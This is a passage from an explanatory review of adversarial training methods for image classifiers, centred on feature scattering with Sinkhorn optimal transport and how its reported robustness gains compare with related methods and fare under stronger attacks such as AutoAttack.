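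The cosine distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. For a batch of n images, the n × n table C compares every clean image with every perturbed one. The transport distance 𝒟(μ, ν) is the least total cost Σ γᵢⱼCᵢⱼ over all transport plans γ, whose rows and columns here each add up to 1/n.

Finding the exact plan for every batch would be slow, so Zhang and Wang use the Sinkhorn algorithm. It solves a slightly different problem, which the code module *bregman pytorch* writes as minimising the matching cost plus a regularisation term, λ Σ γᵢⱼ log γᵢⱼ. This term favours plans that spread each image's weight over several partners. The solution has a simple form, given in the tutorial *Advanced Topics on Sinkhorn Algorithm*:

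$$\gamma_{ij}=a_i\,b_j\,\exp\!\big((f_i+g_j-C_{ij})/\lambda\big).$$

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the weights of the images, 1/n each, and fᵢ and gⱼ are adjustable numbers, one fᵢ for each row and one gⱼ for each column (these fᵢ are unrelated to the logits f(x)). The algorithm sets the fᵢ so that every row has the right total, then the gⱼ so that every column does. The second adjustment changes the row totals, so the algorithm repeats both steps until the table hardly changes. When λ is small, low-cost matches receive much more weight than high-cost ones. Zhang and Wang set λ to 0.01, on a cost scale from 0 to 2.

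### One training update

For each batch, the algorithm does the following:

1. Copy the network and compute the logits of the clean images.
2. Add random noise between −ε and ε to every colour value.
3. Compute the logits of the noisy images, the cost table C and the Sinkhorn plan.
4. Take the gradient of the transport distance with respect to every noisy image.
5. Take a signed step along this gradient, as in PGD, and clip the result to the ball and to the permitted colour range.
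6. Compute the cross-entropy loss of the original network on the perturbed images, using softened versions of the correct labels, and update the parameters.

Step 2 is necessary for the same reason that VAT needs a random direction. Without noise, the transport plan could match each image with itself, and the transport distance and its gradient would both be zero.

Zhang and Wang use a budget of 8/255, one gradient step per batch and 200 passes through the training set. In their test script, *fs eval*, the budget is 8/255 × 2 because colour values range from −1 to 1 rather than from 0 to 1. They train a residual network with 28 layers, ten times as wide as the basic design.

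Zhang and Wang soften the labels with label smoothing of 0.5, an unusually high value. The target gives the correct class only about half of the probability and divides the rest among the other nine classes. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper had not seen so much smoothing in adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and asked for results with less smoothing and for results from standard adversarial training with the same amount.

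Each feature scattering update takes two backward passes through the network, one for the perturbation and one for the parameters. VAT takes three, and seven-step PGD training takes eight. Feature scattering needs less computation than this PGD training because it takes only one perturbation step. With an equal number of steps, it would need more, because it also runs the Sinkhorn algorithm.

### An example with two images

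Suppose a batch has two images with clean features (1, 0) and (0, 1), which point at 0° and 90°, and a perturbation can turn each feature by 60°.

If both turn towards each other, they end at 60° and 30°. Each is then 60° from its own clean position, a cosine distance of 1 − cos 60° = 0.5, but only 30° from the other's, a cosine distance of 1 − cos 30° = 0.134. The transport plan uses the smaller distance and matches each image to the other's clean position, so the distance between the clean and perturbed batches is 0.134. The images have nearly swapped positions, so the batch as a whole has changed much less than either image alone.

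If the two images instead turn away from each other, they end at −60° and 150°. Matching each image with the other would now have a transport cost of 1.866 per image, so the plan matches each image with itself and the distance is 0.5. The transport distance is therefore larger when the two images spread apart than when they trade places.

A third movement shows the limits of this description. If both images turn 60° in the same direction, they end at 60° and 150°, still at right angles to each other. The average distance is 0.5 when each image is matched with itself and 1.0 when the matches are swapped, so the transport distance is again 0.5. The transport distance is lower when one image moves into a place that another has left, but moving the images apart does not in itself raise it.

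Zhang and Wang also tested two simpler rules. Identity matching always compares an image with its own clean version, while uniform matching compares it equally with every clean image in the batch.

| Movement of the two images | Identity | Uniform | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards each other | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Both in the same direction | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Away from each other | 0.50 | 1.18 | 0.50 |

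Identity matching gives the three movements the same score. Uniform matching scores moving apart much higher, because its score grows with distance from all the clean images, including those that were already far away.

The table compares finished movements, while the algorithm takes a gradient at its starting point. Suppose the random noise has turned the two images 10° towards each other, to 10° and 80°. Each is still much closer to its own clean position than to the other's, so the plan matches it with itself. The gradient then pushes each image further from its clean position and towards the other image. The distance between the clean and perturbed batches rises until the two images meet at 45°, then falls. A single gradient at the start does not reflect this later fall, so for two dissimilar images the first step is the same as under identity matching.

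### Which direction the gradient gives

The same reasoning works for a whole batch. Let zᵢ and z′ⱼ be the features of clean image i and perturbed image j, rescaled to length 1. For a fixed plan, the transport cost is

$$\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\,(1-z_i^{\top}z'_j)=1-\sum_j m_j^{\top}z'_j,\qquad m_j=\sum_i\gamma_{ij}z_i.$$

The vector mⱼ is a weighted sum of the clean features, and raising the cost means turning z′ⱼ away from it. The three matching rules differ only in the direction of mⱼ. Under identity matching, an image moves away from its own clean features; under uniform matching, from the average of the whole batch; and under transport matching, from an average of the clean images the plan matches it with.

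The number of images in this average depends on λ. For two clean images at right angles, swapping has a transport cost of 1, a hundred times λ, and the plan puts practically all the weight on the self-match. If their features are 4° apart, the cost is 0.0024, and the plan puts about 56% of the weight on the self-match and 44% on the swap. A cost of 0.01, equal to λ, corresponds to an angle of about 8°, so the plan mixes images whose logits are within several degrees of each other. In a trained classifier, these will mostly be images assigned to the same class.

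The coupling therefore probably acts mainly within classes. Moving a cat image's features toward those of another cat in the batch adds little transport distance, because the plan can rematch the two images. To add more, the perturbation has to move the features outside the group of cats. That could make it more useful for training than a perturbation that only moves them within the group, although the calculation does not prove this.

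This analysis holds the plan fixed while the images change, but the transport distance depends on the images through both the costs and the plan, which the Sinkhorn algorithm computes from the costs. The first NeurIPS reviewer of Zhang and Wang found their algorithm unclear on this point, and assumed that it estimates the plan first and then ignores the plan's dependence on the images. In *attack_methods.py*, a separate transport routine takes both sets of logits and returns one number, which the code then differentiates. Whether the plan stays fixed depends on that routine. It does not have to, because the Sinkhorn plan can also be differentiated. *A Unified Framework for Implicit Sinkhorn Differentiation* (Eisenberger, 2022) compares several methods for doing so.

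If the optimal plan is exact and unique, holding it fixed gives the same gradient as differentiating through it. The plan already minimises the cost, so a tiny change in it has no first-order effect. With Sinkhorn regularisation the two gradients can differ, but in the two-image case with λ = 0.01 the difference is noticeable only when the average costs of the two matchings are within about 0.05 of each other, which again happens when the images are similar.

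### Comparison with VAT

| | VAT | Feature scattering |
|---|---|---|
| Labels needed for the perturbation | None | None |
| Starting point | Random direction, tiny length | Random point in the ℓ∞ ball |
| Quantity that the perturbation raises | KL divergence between predicted probabilities | Transport distance between sets of logits |
| Images considered at once | One | The whole batch |
| Step | Gradient rescaled to ℓ2 length ε | Sign of the gradient, clipped to the ℓ∞ ball |
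| Use in training | Penalty alongside the usual loss | Perturbed images replace the clean ones |
| Can learn from unlabelled images | Yes | No |

With identity matching, feature scattering would be very close to VAT. Near the clean image, the cosine distance between an image's clean and perturbed logits is approximately quadratic in the perturbation, like the KL divergence. Its gradient at a small random perturbation r is approximately Hr, where H is now the table of second derivatives of the cosine distance, so one gradient step is one round of power iteration. However, feature scattering starts from noise as large as the whole budget, where the quadratic approximation may be poor. It also has VAT's sign problem.

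Cosine distance and KL divergence measure different changes. If the logits of a two-class model go from (2, 1) to (4, 2), the probability of the first class rises from 0.73 to 0.88, and the KL divergence is about 0.08. The cosine distance is zero, because doubling both logits leaves their direction unchanged. If the logits go from (2, −2) to (7, 3), the gap between them is still 4, so the probabilities are the same and the KL divergence is zero, but the cosine distance is about 0.63. An attack on the cosine distance can therefore use part of its perturbation budget on changes that do not affect the prediction. One reviewer of Zhang and Wang asked them to justify using cosine distance, and the choice does seem to need justification.

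The two methods also differ in their training targets. VAT trains the model to match its own prediction for the clean image, while feature scattering trains it to predict the correct label. Feature scattering therefore needs labels for training, though not for its attack, and it cannot use unlabelled images the way Uesato and colleagues and Carmon and colleagues did.

With the parameters and random starts fixed, replacing one image in a batch can change feature scattering's perturbations of the other images, because the new image alters the cost table and therefore the plan. VAT's perturbations of the other images stay the same. By this criterion, the label "inter-sample regularization" fits feature scattering but not VAT, although Zhang and Wang list VAT under it in their review of earlier work.

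Batch normalisation, a common network component, complicates the test. During training it rescales features using averages over the current batch, so the images in a batch affect each other slightly under any method. Zhang and Wang's code avoids this during the attack by switching the copied network to test mode, which uses stored averages instead of the batch's own. The transport plan is then the only link between the images.

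### Does training add a coupled regulariser?

The version that Zhang and Wang submitted to NeurIPS also included a theorem on this point. It describes their training as the ordinary loss plus a regulariser (a term that constrains the model) that couples all the inputs. According to the decision summary, the reviewers agreed after discussion that the theorem was meaningless and recommended removing it.

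Their argument is easy to follow in symbols. For any rule that turns x into x′, we can write

$$L(\theta,x'_i,y_i)=L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\underbrace{L(\theta,x'_i,y_i)-L(\theta,x_i,y_i)}_{R_i}.$$

Calling Rᵢ a regulariser adds no information, because Rᵢ is whatever remains after subtracting the ordinary loss, and any training objective has such a remainder. The theorem also lacks a formal definition of "coupled". Adding a vanishingly small term that involves several inputs would make any uncoupled regulariser coupled without changing how the method behaves.

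The replacement test shows that feature scattering couples images, but the coupling extends only to images in the current batch. A different random batch gives an image different partners, so batch size may matter a great deal. If a batch had only a few images from each of many classes, the plan would rematch almost none of them, and feature scattering would approach identity matching. A reviewer therefore asked Zhang and Wang for results with different batch sizes.

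### The original results

Zhang and Wang compared feature scattering with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. PGD-20 and PGD-100 are PGD attacks with 20 and 100 steps. CW-100 also takes 100 steps, but instead of the cross-entropy loss it uses a margin loss, based on the gap between the logit of the correct class and the highest other logit. These are the accuracies that they reported in 2019:

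| Dataset and training | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | CW-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial | 85.7% | 44.9% | 44.8% | 45.4% |
| CIFAR-10, feature scattering | 90.0% | 70.5% | 68.6% | 60.6% |
| SVHN, standard adversarial | 93.9% | 47.9% | 46.0% | 47.3% |
| SVHN, feature scattering | 96.2% | 62.9% | 52.0% | 50.8% |
| CIFAR-100, standard adversarial | 59.9% | 22.6% | 22.3% | 23.0% |
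| CIFAR-100, feature scattering | 73.9% | 47.2% | 46.2% | 30.6% |

Feature scattering had the higher accuracy in every column, including on unchanged images, where more robust models usually do worse. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under PGD-20 was 25.6 points higher.

However, the size of the advantage depends heavily on the attack. Under CW-100 it was 15.2 points on CIFAR-10, 7.6 on CIFAR-100 and 3.5 on SVHN. The standard models' accuracy changed by less than two points across the three attacks, while the feature-scattering models lost 9.9, 16.6 and 12.1 points on these datasets between PGD-20 and CW-100. A robust model should give similar results under attacks that search the same ball with enough steps. If its accuracy drops sharply when the attacker changes the loss, the first attack was probably not finding the worst perturbations.

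The first reviewer of Zhang and Wang suspected gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead an attack, because of the 8-point gap between PGD-100 and CW-100 on CIFAR-10. The reviewers were also suspicious because the submitted paper reported that adversarial examples made on an undefended network, without access to the defended one, lowered the defended network's accuracy to 59.7%. CW-100 lowered it less even with full access, although such transferred attacks are usually very weak against robust models. Zhang and Wang replied that they had entered the wrong numbers, which came from an attack with full access. The first reviewer accepted the explanation and raised the paper's score from 5 to 7, but found it somewhat concerning that nobody had noticed the error before submission.

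Another reviewer objected to how Zhang and Wang combined repeated attacks, since they seemed to run the attack five times on the whole test set and report the run with the lowest accuracy. An attacker needs only one success per image, so the correct procedure counts an image as misclassified if any of the five runs fools the model. If each run fooled the model on a different 5% of the images, accuracy would fall by 5 points under the first method and 25 under the second.

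Zhang and Wang say on their project page that the results of attacks with and without access to the model, taken together, show a real improvement and not gradient masking. As the reviewers had urged, they released their code and a trained CIFAR-10 model with *Feature-Scattering Adversarial Training* (2019), so other researchers could test this claim. Stronger attacks later lowered the model's robust accuracy considerably.

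### What the matching contributes

Feature scattering differs from the standard method in several ways, including label smoothing, a single-step attack and the matching rule. Zhang and Wang therefore trained more CIFAR-10 models, changing only the perturbation. The random variant adds noise within the ball, and the supervised variant uses the correct label to raise the classification loss. The other three use feature scattering with the matching rules from the two-image example.

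| Perturbation during training | Clean | PGD-20 | CW-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 95.3% | 29.9% | 26.2% |
| Supervised | 86.9% | 56.0% | 50.3% |
| Feature scattering, identity matching | 87.4% | 57.5% | 50.6% |
| Feature scattering, uniform matching | 90.0% | 57.1% | 51.4% |
| Feature scattering, transport matching | 90.0% | 70.5% | 60.6% |

The supervised variant does not use feature scattering, but its accuracy under PGD-20 is still 11.1 points higher than the standard adversarially trained model's 44.9%. Those 11.1 points of feature scattering's 25.6-point advantage must come from the rest of the training recipe, perhaps mostly from label smoothing. The comparison with standard adversarial training therefore overstates how much the new perturbation contributes.

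Identity matching is the closest test of the coupling because it removes only the links between images and keeps the unlabelled attack on the logits. It reached 57.5% accuracy under PGD-20, 1.5 points above the supervised variant, and the two were practically equal under CW-100. Removing labels alone therefore helped little, which is also evidence against label leaking being the supervised variant's main weakness. Replacing identity matching with transport matching added 13.0 points under PGD-20, 10.0 under CW-100 and 2.6 on clean images.

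Uniform matching also uses the whole batch, but its robust accuracy was within one percentage point of identity matching's under both attacks. On these figures, comparing images with each other is not enough, and the benefit depends on matching each perturbed image with the clean images it resembles. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the transport plan mainly prevents images of the same class from trading places.

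The ablation has two weaknesses. First, all five models share settings that may suit the full method best, and at least one of these, label smoothing, has a large effect. In a supplementary experiment by Zhang and Wang, accuracy against the strongest attack was about 65% with label smoothing of 0.8 and about 60% with 0.5. That difference is half as large as the one between transport and identity matching. Second, the ablation relies on the same attacks as the main results. If transport matching makes the gradients less useful to an attacker, its accuracy would be higher than the other variants' even if the model were no more robust. Ruling this out would require stronger attacks on all the variants, not just the final model.

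## What other training methods use relations between samples?

Feature scattering uses relations between images only to choose the perturbations. Other methods use them elsewhere in training. Some train on mixtures of two images, while others penalise distances between the features of different images or of whole batches. A few work on graphs, where the dataset itself records which samples are related.

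### Mixing two images

Mixup is a form of data augmentation that draws two training images at random and trains the model on a weighted average of them. For a mixing weight s between 0 and 1, the mixed image and its loss are

$$\tilde x=s\,x_i+(1-s)\,x_j,\qquad \tilde L=s\,L(\theta,\tilde x,y_i)+(1-s)\,L(\theta,\tilde x,y_j).$$

If s is 0.7 and the images show a cat and a ship, each colour value is 70% of the cat image's value plus 30% of the ship image's, and the loss weights the two labels in the same proportions. This encourages the model's output to change gradually along the straight line between the two images. Mixup does not use the distance between the images or whether they share a class.

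*Interpolated Adversarial Training* (Lamb, Verma and colleagues, 2019) combines mixup with adversarial training to recover some of the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses. Each update computes the mixup loss on a clean batch, attacks each image separately with seven steps of PGD, then mixes the attacked images with each other and computes the mixup loss on them. The model trains on the average of the two losses. The method therefore uses relations between samples when it mixes images, but not when it attacks them.

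These accuracies are for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255. The one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a signed gradient step of size ε.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 43.1% | 0.0% |
| Mixup only | 96.8% | 67.4% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial | 87.7% | 58.1% | 45.1% |
| Interpolated adversarial, with mixup | 93.6% | 66.2% | 45.1% |

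Mixup alone gives practically no robustness, yet it does better than adversarial training under FGSM, so a one-step attack is a poor test for these methods. Combining mixup with adversarial training raised clean accuracy by 5.9 points and left accuracy under PGD-20 unchanged. The adversarial training baseline also used both clean and attacked images, so the improvement should come from the mixing.

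The result did not hold on SVHN, where mixing raised clean accuracy from 93.9% to 96.5% but lowered accuracy under PGD-20 from 46.5% to 41.6%. Manifold mixup, a variant that mixes features at a randomly chosen layer, avoided this drop and reached 47.2% under the same attack.

Lamb and colleagues also tested a smaller CIFAR-10 network with up to 1,000 PGD steps and with attacks transferred from other models. Accuracy hardly changed after 100 steps, and transferred attacks reduced it less than direct ones. Both results are good signs, but all of these attacks follow the gradient of the same classification loss.

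Lamb and colleagues give a theoretical reason why mixing should preserve robustness. For a two-class model, under several assumptions, they prove that the mixed loss on attacked images is approximately an upper bound on an adversarial loss with an additional perturbation. The approximation is best when one image dominates the mixture. However, they drew the mixup weight s uniformly, so the weight in their error terms averages only two-thirds, and the neglected terms may not be small. The drop on SVHN is another reason not to rely on the bound.

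In adversarial interpolation training, which Zhang and Xu proposed in 2020, the attack perturbs an image within the budget so that its features move towards those of another image. The method also adjusts the label used in training. The perturbed image stays within the ball around the original and still looks like it, whereas a mixup image can be far outside the ball around either of the images it combines.

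Serbes and Baytaş (2024), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Adversarial Training with Diverse Attacks*, list the originally reported CIFAR-10 results for this method: 90.3% clean accuracy, 73.0% under PGD-100 and 68.7% under CW-100. The CW-100 accuracy is 8.1 points higher than that of feature scattering. These tests used only FGSM, PGD and CW attacks, and stronger attacks later lowered the robust accuracy considerably.

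### Pairing the outputs of two images

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed two penalties that make pairs of logits more similar. Adversarial logit pairing compares an image with its own perturbed copy, much like the penalty in TRADES. Clean logit pairing compares two different training images, so only this version uses a relation between samples. For a batch of m images, its loss is

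$$J_{\text{clean}}+\kappa\,\frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m/2}\big\|f(x_i)-f(x_{i+m/2})\big\|_2^2,$$

where J_clean is the ordinary training loss on the clean batch, f(x) is the list of logits and κ sets the weight of the penalty. The algorithm pairs the images at random, so on a dataset with ten classes most pairs come from different classes.

Clean pairing penalizes differences between the logits of two randomly drawn images, which seems odd when one shows a cat and the other a ship. Kannan and colleagues included it only as a control, and were surprised when it gave high accuracy under attack on MNIST and SVHN. The pairs themselves seem to contribute little, because the average squared distance between the logits of two independently drawn images is twice the variance of the logits over the dataset. The penalty therefore discourages overall spread in the logits.

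A model can reduce this penalty by shrinking all its logits. For example, if it gives a cat image the logits (4, 0) and a ship image (0, 4), the squared distance between them is 32. Halving the logits lowers the squared distance to 8 and leaves both predictions correct, though the probability of each falls from 0.98 to 0.88. Kannan and colleagues suspected something similar and penalised the size of the logits directly, which worked better than clean pairing on MNIST.

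The apparent robustness was also misleading. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) found in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that clean pairing only makes adversarial examples harder to find by following gradients.

Kannan and colleagues reported that adversarial pairing increased accuracy on ImageNet from 3.9% with adversarial training alone to 27.9%, under attacks of up to ten steps that aim for a particular wrong class. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, later reduced the accuracy of a model trained this way to 0.6% with a stronger attack of the same type.

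*Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) argues that adversarial pairing, too, constrains the logits. The classification loss on attacked images already raises the correct logit and lowers the others, so the pairing term cannot be judged separately from this loss.

### Triplets of images

Metric learning trains a model to place similar samples close together. It uses class labels to decide which images should be close, whereas clean logit pairing ignores class when it forms pairs. Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019) applied metric learning to adversarial training in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, after observing that attacks move an image's features into the region of the wrong class.

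Each of their triplets has an anchor a, which is an attacked image, a positive p, which is a different clean image of the same class, and a negative n, which is a clean image of another class. The triplet loss is

$$L_{\text{trip}}=\max\big(0,\;D(a,p)-D(a,n)+m\big),\qquad D(u,v)=1-\frac{|h(u)^{\top}h(v)|}{\|h(u)\|_2\,\|h(v)\|_2}.$$

Here h(u) is the vector of features in the layer before the logits, and m is a margin. The loss is zero once the anchor is closer to the positive than to the negative by at least m. Mao and colleagues add a multiple of this loss to the classification loss on the attacked image, along with a small penalty on the length of the feature vectors. They compute the attack with ordinary PGD, so the positive and negative affect the training loss but not the perturbation.

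Suppose the features have two dimensions and the margin is 0.1. The positive is a clean image of a cat, with features at 0°, and the negative is a clean image of a dog, at 60°. The anchor is an image of another cat, whose features an attack has turned to 40°. The distance from the anchor to the positive is 1 − cos 40° = 0.234, and the distance to the negative is 1 − cos 20° = 0.060. The loss is 0.234 − 0.060 + 0.1 = 0.274, so training turns the anchor's features towards those of the clean cat and away from those of the dog. If the anchor's features move back to 20°, the two distances become 0.060 and 0.234, and the loss is zero.

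If the negative were a ship at 90° instead of the dog, the loss for the original anchor would be 0.234 − 0.357 + 0.1, which is below zero, so the triplet would have no effect on training. Mao and colleagues therefore use the closest image of another class among a random batch of candidates. Searching 500 candidates made each training step take about 50% longer.

On CIFAR-10, they compared random with nearest negatives:

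| Training | Clean | PGD-20, one start | PGD-20, 20 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 87.1% | 45.7% | 45.2% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 89.8% | 48.5% | 46.0% |
| Triplet, random negative | 81.0% | 49.9% | 45.6% |
| Triplet, nearest negative | 86.2% | 51.6% | 50.0% |

The two triplet methods differ by only 1.7 points when the attack uses one random start, but by 4.5 points when it uses 20. With 20 starts, the version with random negatives is practically level with standard adversarial training, so almost all of the improvement depends on choosing a nearby negative. This is one of the clearer signs that neighbourhood relations can help, and the weaker one-start attack would have hidden most of it.

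The improvement was much smaller on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, where accuracy with 20 starts was 20.5%, compared with 19.3% for standard adversarial training. Mao and colleagues also measured how far misclassified attacked images lay from clean images of the wrong class, relative to the average distance within that class. This ratio rose from 1.05 to 1.09 on CIFAR-10 but stayed at 0.99 on Tiny ImageNet, so the triplet loss did not produce the intended separation there. Their other tests included CW attacks, transferred attacks and attacks measured in other norms.

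In *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2020), the attack shifts an image's texture, content and predicted class towards those of a randomly chosen target image from another class. A margin loss then draws the features of the clean and perturbed versions together and separates the clean image from the target.

They report 80.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20 and 71.8% under CW-100, and also tested with 1,000 PGD steps. The PGD-20 result calls for caution because it is above the 73.71% of the best RobustBench model, and especially because accuracy falls by almost nine points when the attack uses a different loss. Like feature scattering, the method trains with a one-step attack and label smoothing.

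### Transport in the training loss

Sinkhorn adversarial training uses optimal transport in the opposite direction from feature scattering. Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021), in *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, perturb each image with ordinary PGD, then train the model to reduce the transport distance between the clean and attacked batches. Their loss is

$$L(\text{attacked batch})+S_\sigma(\mu,\nu),\qquad S_\sigma(\mu,\nu)=W_\sigma(\mu,\nu)-\tfrac12W_\sigma(\mu,\mu)-\tfrac12W_\sigma(\nu,\nu).$$

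W_σ is the regularised transport cost between the two sets of logits, with squared Euclidean distance as the cost and σ as the Sinkhorn parameter λ. The last two terms remove the cost that regularisation creates even between identical batches.

This penalty is weaker than adversarial logit pairing. Without regularisation, matching every image with its own adversarial copy is one possible transport plan, so the transport cost cannot exceed the average cost of those pairs. If two images trade places, pairing penalises both movements but transport does not. That seems reasonable if both images show cats, but if one shows a cat and the other a ship, only the classification loss corrects the mistake.

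On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network trained this way had 49.3% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255, compared with 46.3% for standard adversarial training. Bouniot and colleagues trained both models until they converged, but theirs trained for 400 passes through the data and the standard model for 200, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the loss from the effect of longer training.

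Bouniot and colleagues also trained a smaller network for 60 passes with each method. Its average accuracy over all budgets up to 16/255 was 44.26% with the transport loss and 44.18% without it, so the advantage almost disappeared. The advantage was about three percentage points when the average included budgets up to 30/255, but they say that people can hardly recognise the images at the upper end of that range.

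More precise matching did not help either. On CIFAR-100, reducing σ from 1 to 0.01, which brings the loss closer to exact transport, lowered the average accuracy for perturbations up to 16/255 from 29.7% to 4.2%. Besides PGD, the experiments included a trust-region attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. Under that attack, an older method that aligns only the means and covariances of the two batches did better on CIFAR-100.

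*SemRoDe* (2024) covers defending language models against attacks that change individual words. An appendix describes a similar Sinkhorn distance between clean and attacked texts.

### A batch compared with itself

Serbes and Baytaş keep the transport distance in the attack but measure it between the perturbed batch and itself, instead of between the clean and perturbed batches, to increase the distance between different samples. They argue that this produces more varied perturbations, and their measurements during training support this.

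The exact transport distance from any batch to itself is zero, because every sample can stay where it is. No perturbation can raise it, so any effect must come from the Sinkhorn regularisation, which forces the plan to match some samples with others.

For two images whose logits have a squared distance c, the plan assigns a share of 1/(1 + e^(c/λ)) to exchanging them. With λ = 0.01, the value used in the experiments, the share is 27% for c = 0.01 but less than 0.005% for c = 0.1. Therefore, only images with almost identical logits contribute much to the distance. The signed gradient step still has full size, however small the gradient is.

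The full method also adds two perturbations within 45° of the main one. These are the reported accuracies:

| Dataset and training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-100 | CW-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, feature scattering | 90.0% | 78.4% | 68.6% | 60.6% |
| CIFAR-10, batch against itself | 90.2% | 78.1% | 71.1% | 57.5% |
| CIFAR-10, with added directions | 92.8% | 91.5% | 66.7% | 53.9% |
| SVHN, feature scattering | 96.2% | 83.5% | 52.0% | 50.8% |
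| SVHN, batch against itself | 96.3% | 95.8% | 55.4% | 48.4% |
| SVHN, with added directions | 97.2% | 97.3% | 50.6% | 42.5% |

The new distance raised accuracy under PGD-100 but lowered it under CW-100 on both datasets. Adding directions improved clean accuracy, but accuracy under both attacks was then lower than with feature scattering. On CIFAR-100, however, the full method did better than feature scattering under both attacks.

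The SVHN model with added directions was slightly more accurate under FGSM than on clean images. An attack that raises the loss should not improve accuracy, so the one-step gradient was probably misleading, or the model had learned to recognise this kind of perturbation. Serbes and Baytaş rule out gradient masking because transferred attacks were weaker than direct ones. This check is useful, but a model can pass it and still mask gradients to some extent.

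### Feature scattering in speaker recognition

Pal, Jati and colleagues (2020) independently compared feature scattering with PGD training in *Adversarial Defense for Deep Speaker Recognition Using Hybrid Adversarial Training*. They trained a network to identify 251 speakers from recordings of English audiobooks and used ten attack steps for both methods, whereas Zhang and Wang had used one for feature scattering and seven for PGD training.

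| Perturbation during training | Clean | PGD-40 | CW-40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the classification loss | 97.3% | 75.6% | 75.3% |
| Feature scattering | 96.1% | 53.2% | 32.5% |
| Both, plus a margin loss | 97.7% | 78.8% | 78.5% |

Feature scattering alone gave lower accuracy than PGD training, by 22 points under the PGD attack and 43 under CW. The model had 96.5% accuracy when the attacker used the feature-scattering objective, so it had learned to resist that attack but not the others. Pal and colleagues suggest that feature scattering lacks a direct way to increase the margin between classes. The number of speakers may also matter, because with 251 classes the transport plan has few samples of the same class to rematch.

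Combining feature scattering with the classification and margin losses improved on PGD training by about three points. In the ablation, adding feature scattering to the classification loss also helped under both attacks. The transport distance may therefore be more useful as an addition to a label-based attack than as a replacement for it. In transfer tests, the combined method did slightly better than PGD training.

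### Relations given by a graph

Some datasets include relations between samples. In a citation network, for example, each node is a paper, and an edge joins two papers if one cites the other. A graph neural network predicts a node's class from the features of the node and its neighbours, so the samples affect each other's predictions even with an ordinary loss.

This causes a problem for VAT. In a two-layer graph network, a prediction typically depends on all nodes up to two edges away. If VAT finds a perturbation for each node separately and applies them all at once, the perturbations interfere with each other. Batch virtual adversarial training either perturbs only nodes that are far enough apart, or optimises the perturbations R of all nodes together:

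$$\max_R\;\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(p_i(X)\,\|\,p_i(X+R)\big).$$

X contains the features of all the nodes, and pᵢ is the prediction for node i. The edges determine how perturbing one node affects the others, but the penalty compares each node's prediction only with the same node's earlier prediction.

Graph adversarial training compares neighbours directly. It looks for the perturbation of node i that makes its prediction differ most from those of its neighbours N(i), then trains the model to reduce the difference:

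$$\max_{\|r_i\|\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_{j\in N(i)} d\big(p(x_i+r_i),\,p(x_j)\big),$$

where d is a measure such as KL divergence. This is useful if linked nodes usually share a class. An edge between a biology paper and a statistics paper would instead train the model to give them similar predictions, although their labels differ.

Like the original VAT, both methods mainly address classification with few labels, not robustness to attack. Photographs don't come linked in a graph, so applying these methods to them would require building one, for instance by linking images with similar features. An attack on the features could then change which images count as neighbours.

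## Did the robustness gains hold up under stronger attacks?

The largest reported gains did not hold up under stronger attacks. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and Wang reported 60.6% accuracy for feature scattering under their strongest attack, and the corresponding figure for adversarial interpolation was 68.7%. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of attacks that lowered both to less than 37%. Standard adversarial training kept 44% accuracy under the same attacks. The triplet loss, which uses relations between samples, did keep most of its smaller gain.

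### Why accuracy under PGD is only an upper bound

A model is robust at an image if it correctly classifies every point in the ball around that image. Nobody can check every point, so researchers run an attack and count the images on which it fails. That count includes every image where the model is robust, plus any where the attack missed a misclassified point. Accuracy under any attack, including PGD, is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

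The bound can be very loose when gradient masking occurs. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, plotted how the loss changes along the gradient direction. The loss rises quickly and stays high for an undefended network, and rises much less for a robust one. With masked gradients, it rises sharply close to the image and then falls, so a large step in this direction ends where the loss is low. The ball still contains adversarial examples, but the gradient at the image does not point towards them.

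Rounding can also mask gradients. For an image with correct class y, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i,$$

where zᵢ is the logit of class i and pᵢ its probability. Suppose a two-class model gives the logits 5 and 0. The wrong class has a probability of 0.0067, so the gradient is small but usable. Multiplying all logits by 100 leaves every predicted class unchanged, but the wrong class now has a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷, which a computer working in single precision rounds to zero. The computed gradient is then exactly zero, and PGD has no direction to follow.

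Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model with this problem. Its accuracy was 79.67% under a gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss but 40.22% under AutoAttack. Dividing its logits by a constant made ordinary PGD much more effective.

### What the four attacks in AutoAttack add

A poorly chosen step size in PGD can make a weak model look robust. AutoAttack begins with Auto-PGD, which adjusts the step size automatically. The first step has size 2ε, the full width of the cube of allowed perturbations, so the attack can explore widely. At set checkpoints, Auto-PGD halves the step size and continues from the best point so far if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving.

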